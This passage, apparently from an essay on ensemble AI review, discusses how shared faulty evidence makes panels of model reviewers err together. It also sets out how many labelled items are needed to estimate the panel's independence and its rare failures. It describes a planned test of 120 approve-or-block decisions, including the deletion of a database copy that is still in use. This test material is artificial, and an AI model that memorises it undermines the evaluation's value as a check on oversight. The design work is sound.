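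They have also written a test for real models but haven't yet run it. It contains 120 decisions, 80 of them unsafe. Each decision comes with three sets of evidence, any one of which would normally be sufficient. In one unsafe case, the proposal is to delete a database copy that is still answering three queries. One set of evidence is faulty and shows no active queries, while the other two show the traffic. Giving the faulty set to three different models would show whether their differences help. Giving one model all three sets, in separate calls, would show whether it misreads good evidence in a consistent way.

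If faulty evidence contains no sign of the fault, even a perfect reader would approve the deletion, so better or more varied models would not help. For example, in Gun's study of loan agreements, all four models missed some thresholds because the passages they received didn't contain them. Separate sources would help, because the fault then causes a disagreement that people can investigate.

An experimenter who plants a fault knows the right answer, so no separate answer key is needed. But the experiment measures what happens after a fault, and the effective number also depends on how common faults are. Suppose three reviewers approve 94% of unsafe actions when their shared evidence is faulty and otherwise err independently on 2% of items. If the evidence is faulty for 5% of items, all of them unsafe actions, the errors correlate at 0.65 and the variance-based count is 1.3. If it is faulty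 for 0.5% of items, the count is 2.2.

### What a few hundred labels would settle

A small set of known correct answers can settle questions that no number of extra votes could. The two panels discussed earlier both have members who agree on 82% of questions, but members of the first are right 90% of the time and members of the second 70%. In a check of 20 randomly chosen answers on which the members agreed, the expected number of mistakes would be about 0.2 for the first panel and five for the second. A rule that picks the second panel if there are two or more mistakes, and the first otherwise, would identify either panel correctly about 97% of the time.

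Estimating the number of independent judgements takes more labels, but not an impractical number. Kohli's interval of 2.07 to 2.31 came from 1,000 items. With 200 items, about the number at which the estimate became stable, the interval would be roughly 1.9 to 2.5, assuming its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. That is wide, but still easily narrow enough to tell two independent judgements from five. The same labels could also be used to measure how accurate each member is, whether the panel beats its best member, and how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

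Rare failures need larger samples. If all members fail together on 1% of items, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such failure, but one is too few to estimate the rate well. In *SynthAVE*, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%. Checking only the items on which members disagree would be worse, because it would miss every common-mode error. It is better to sample both unanimous and disputed items and weight the results by how common each kind is.

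The people who supply the labels must also avoid the panel's sources of error. In *SynthAVE*, a second expert checked the same sample without seeing the panel's verdicts or the first expert's labels, and so was less likely to copy either. But in the database example, an expert who saw only the faulty report would also approve the deletion. All three reviewers would then be scored as correct, and the estimated number of independent judgements would be too high.
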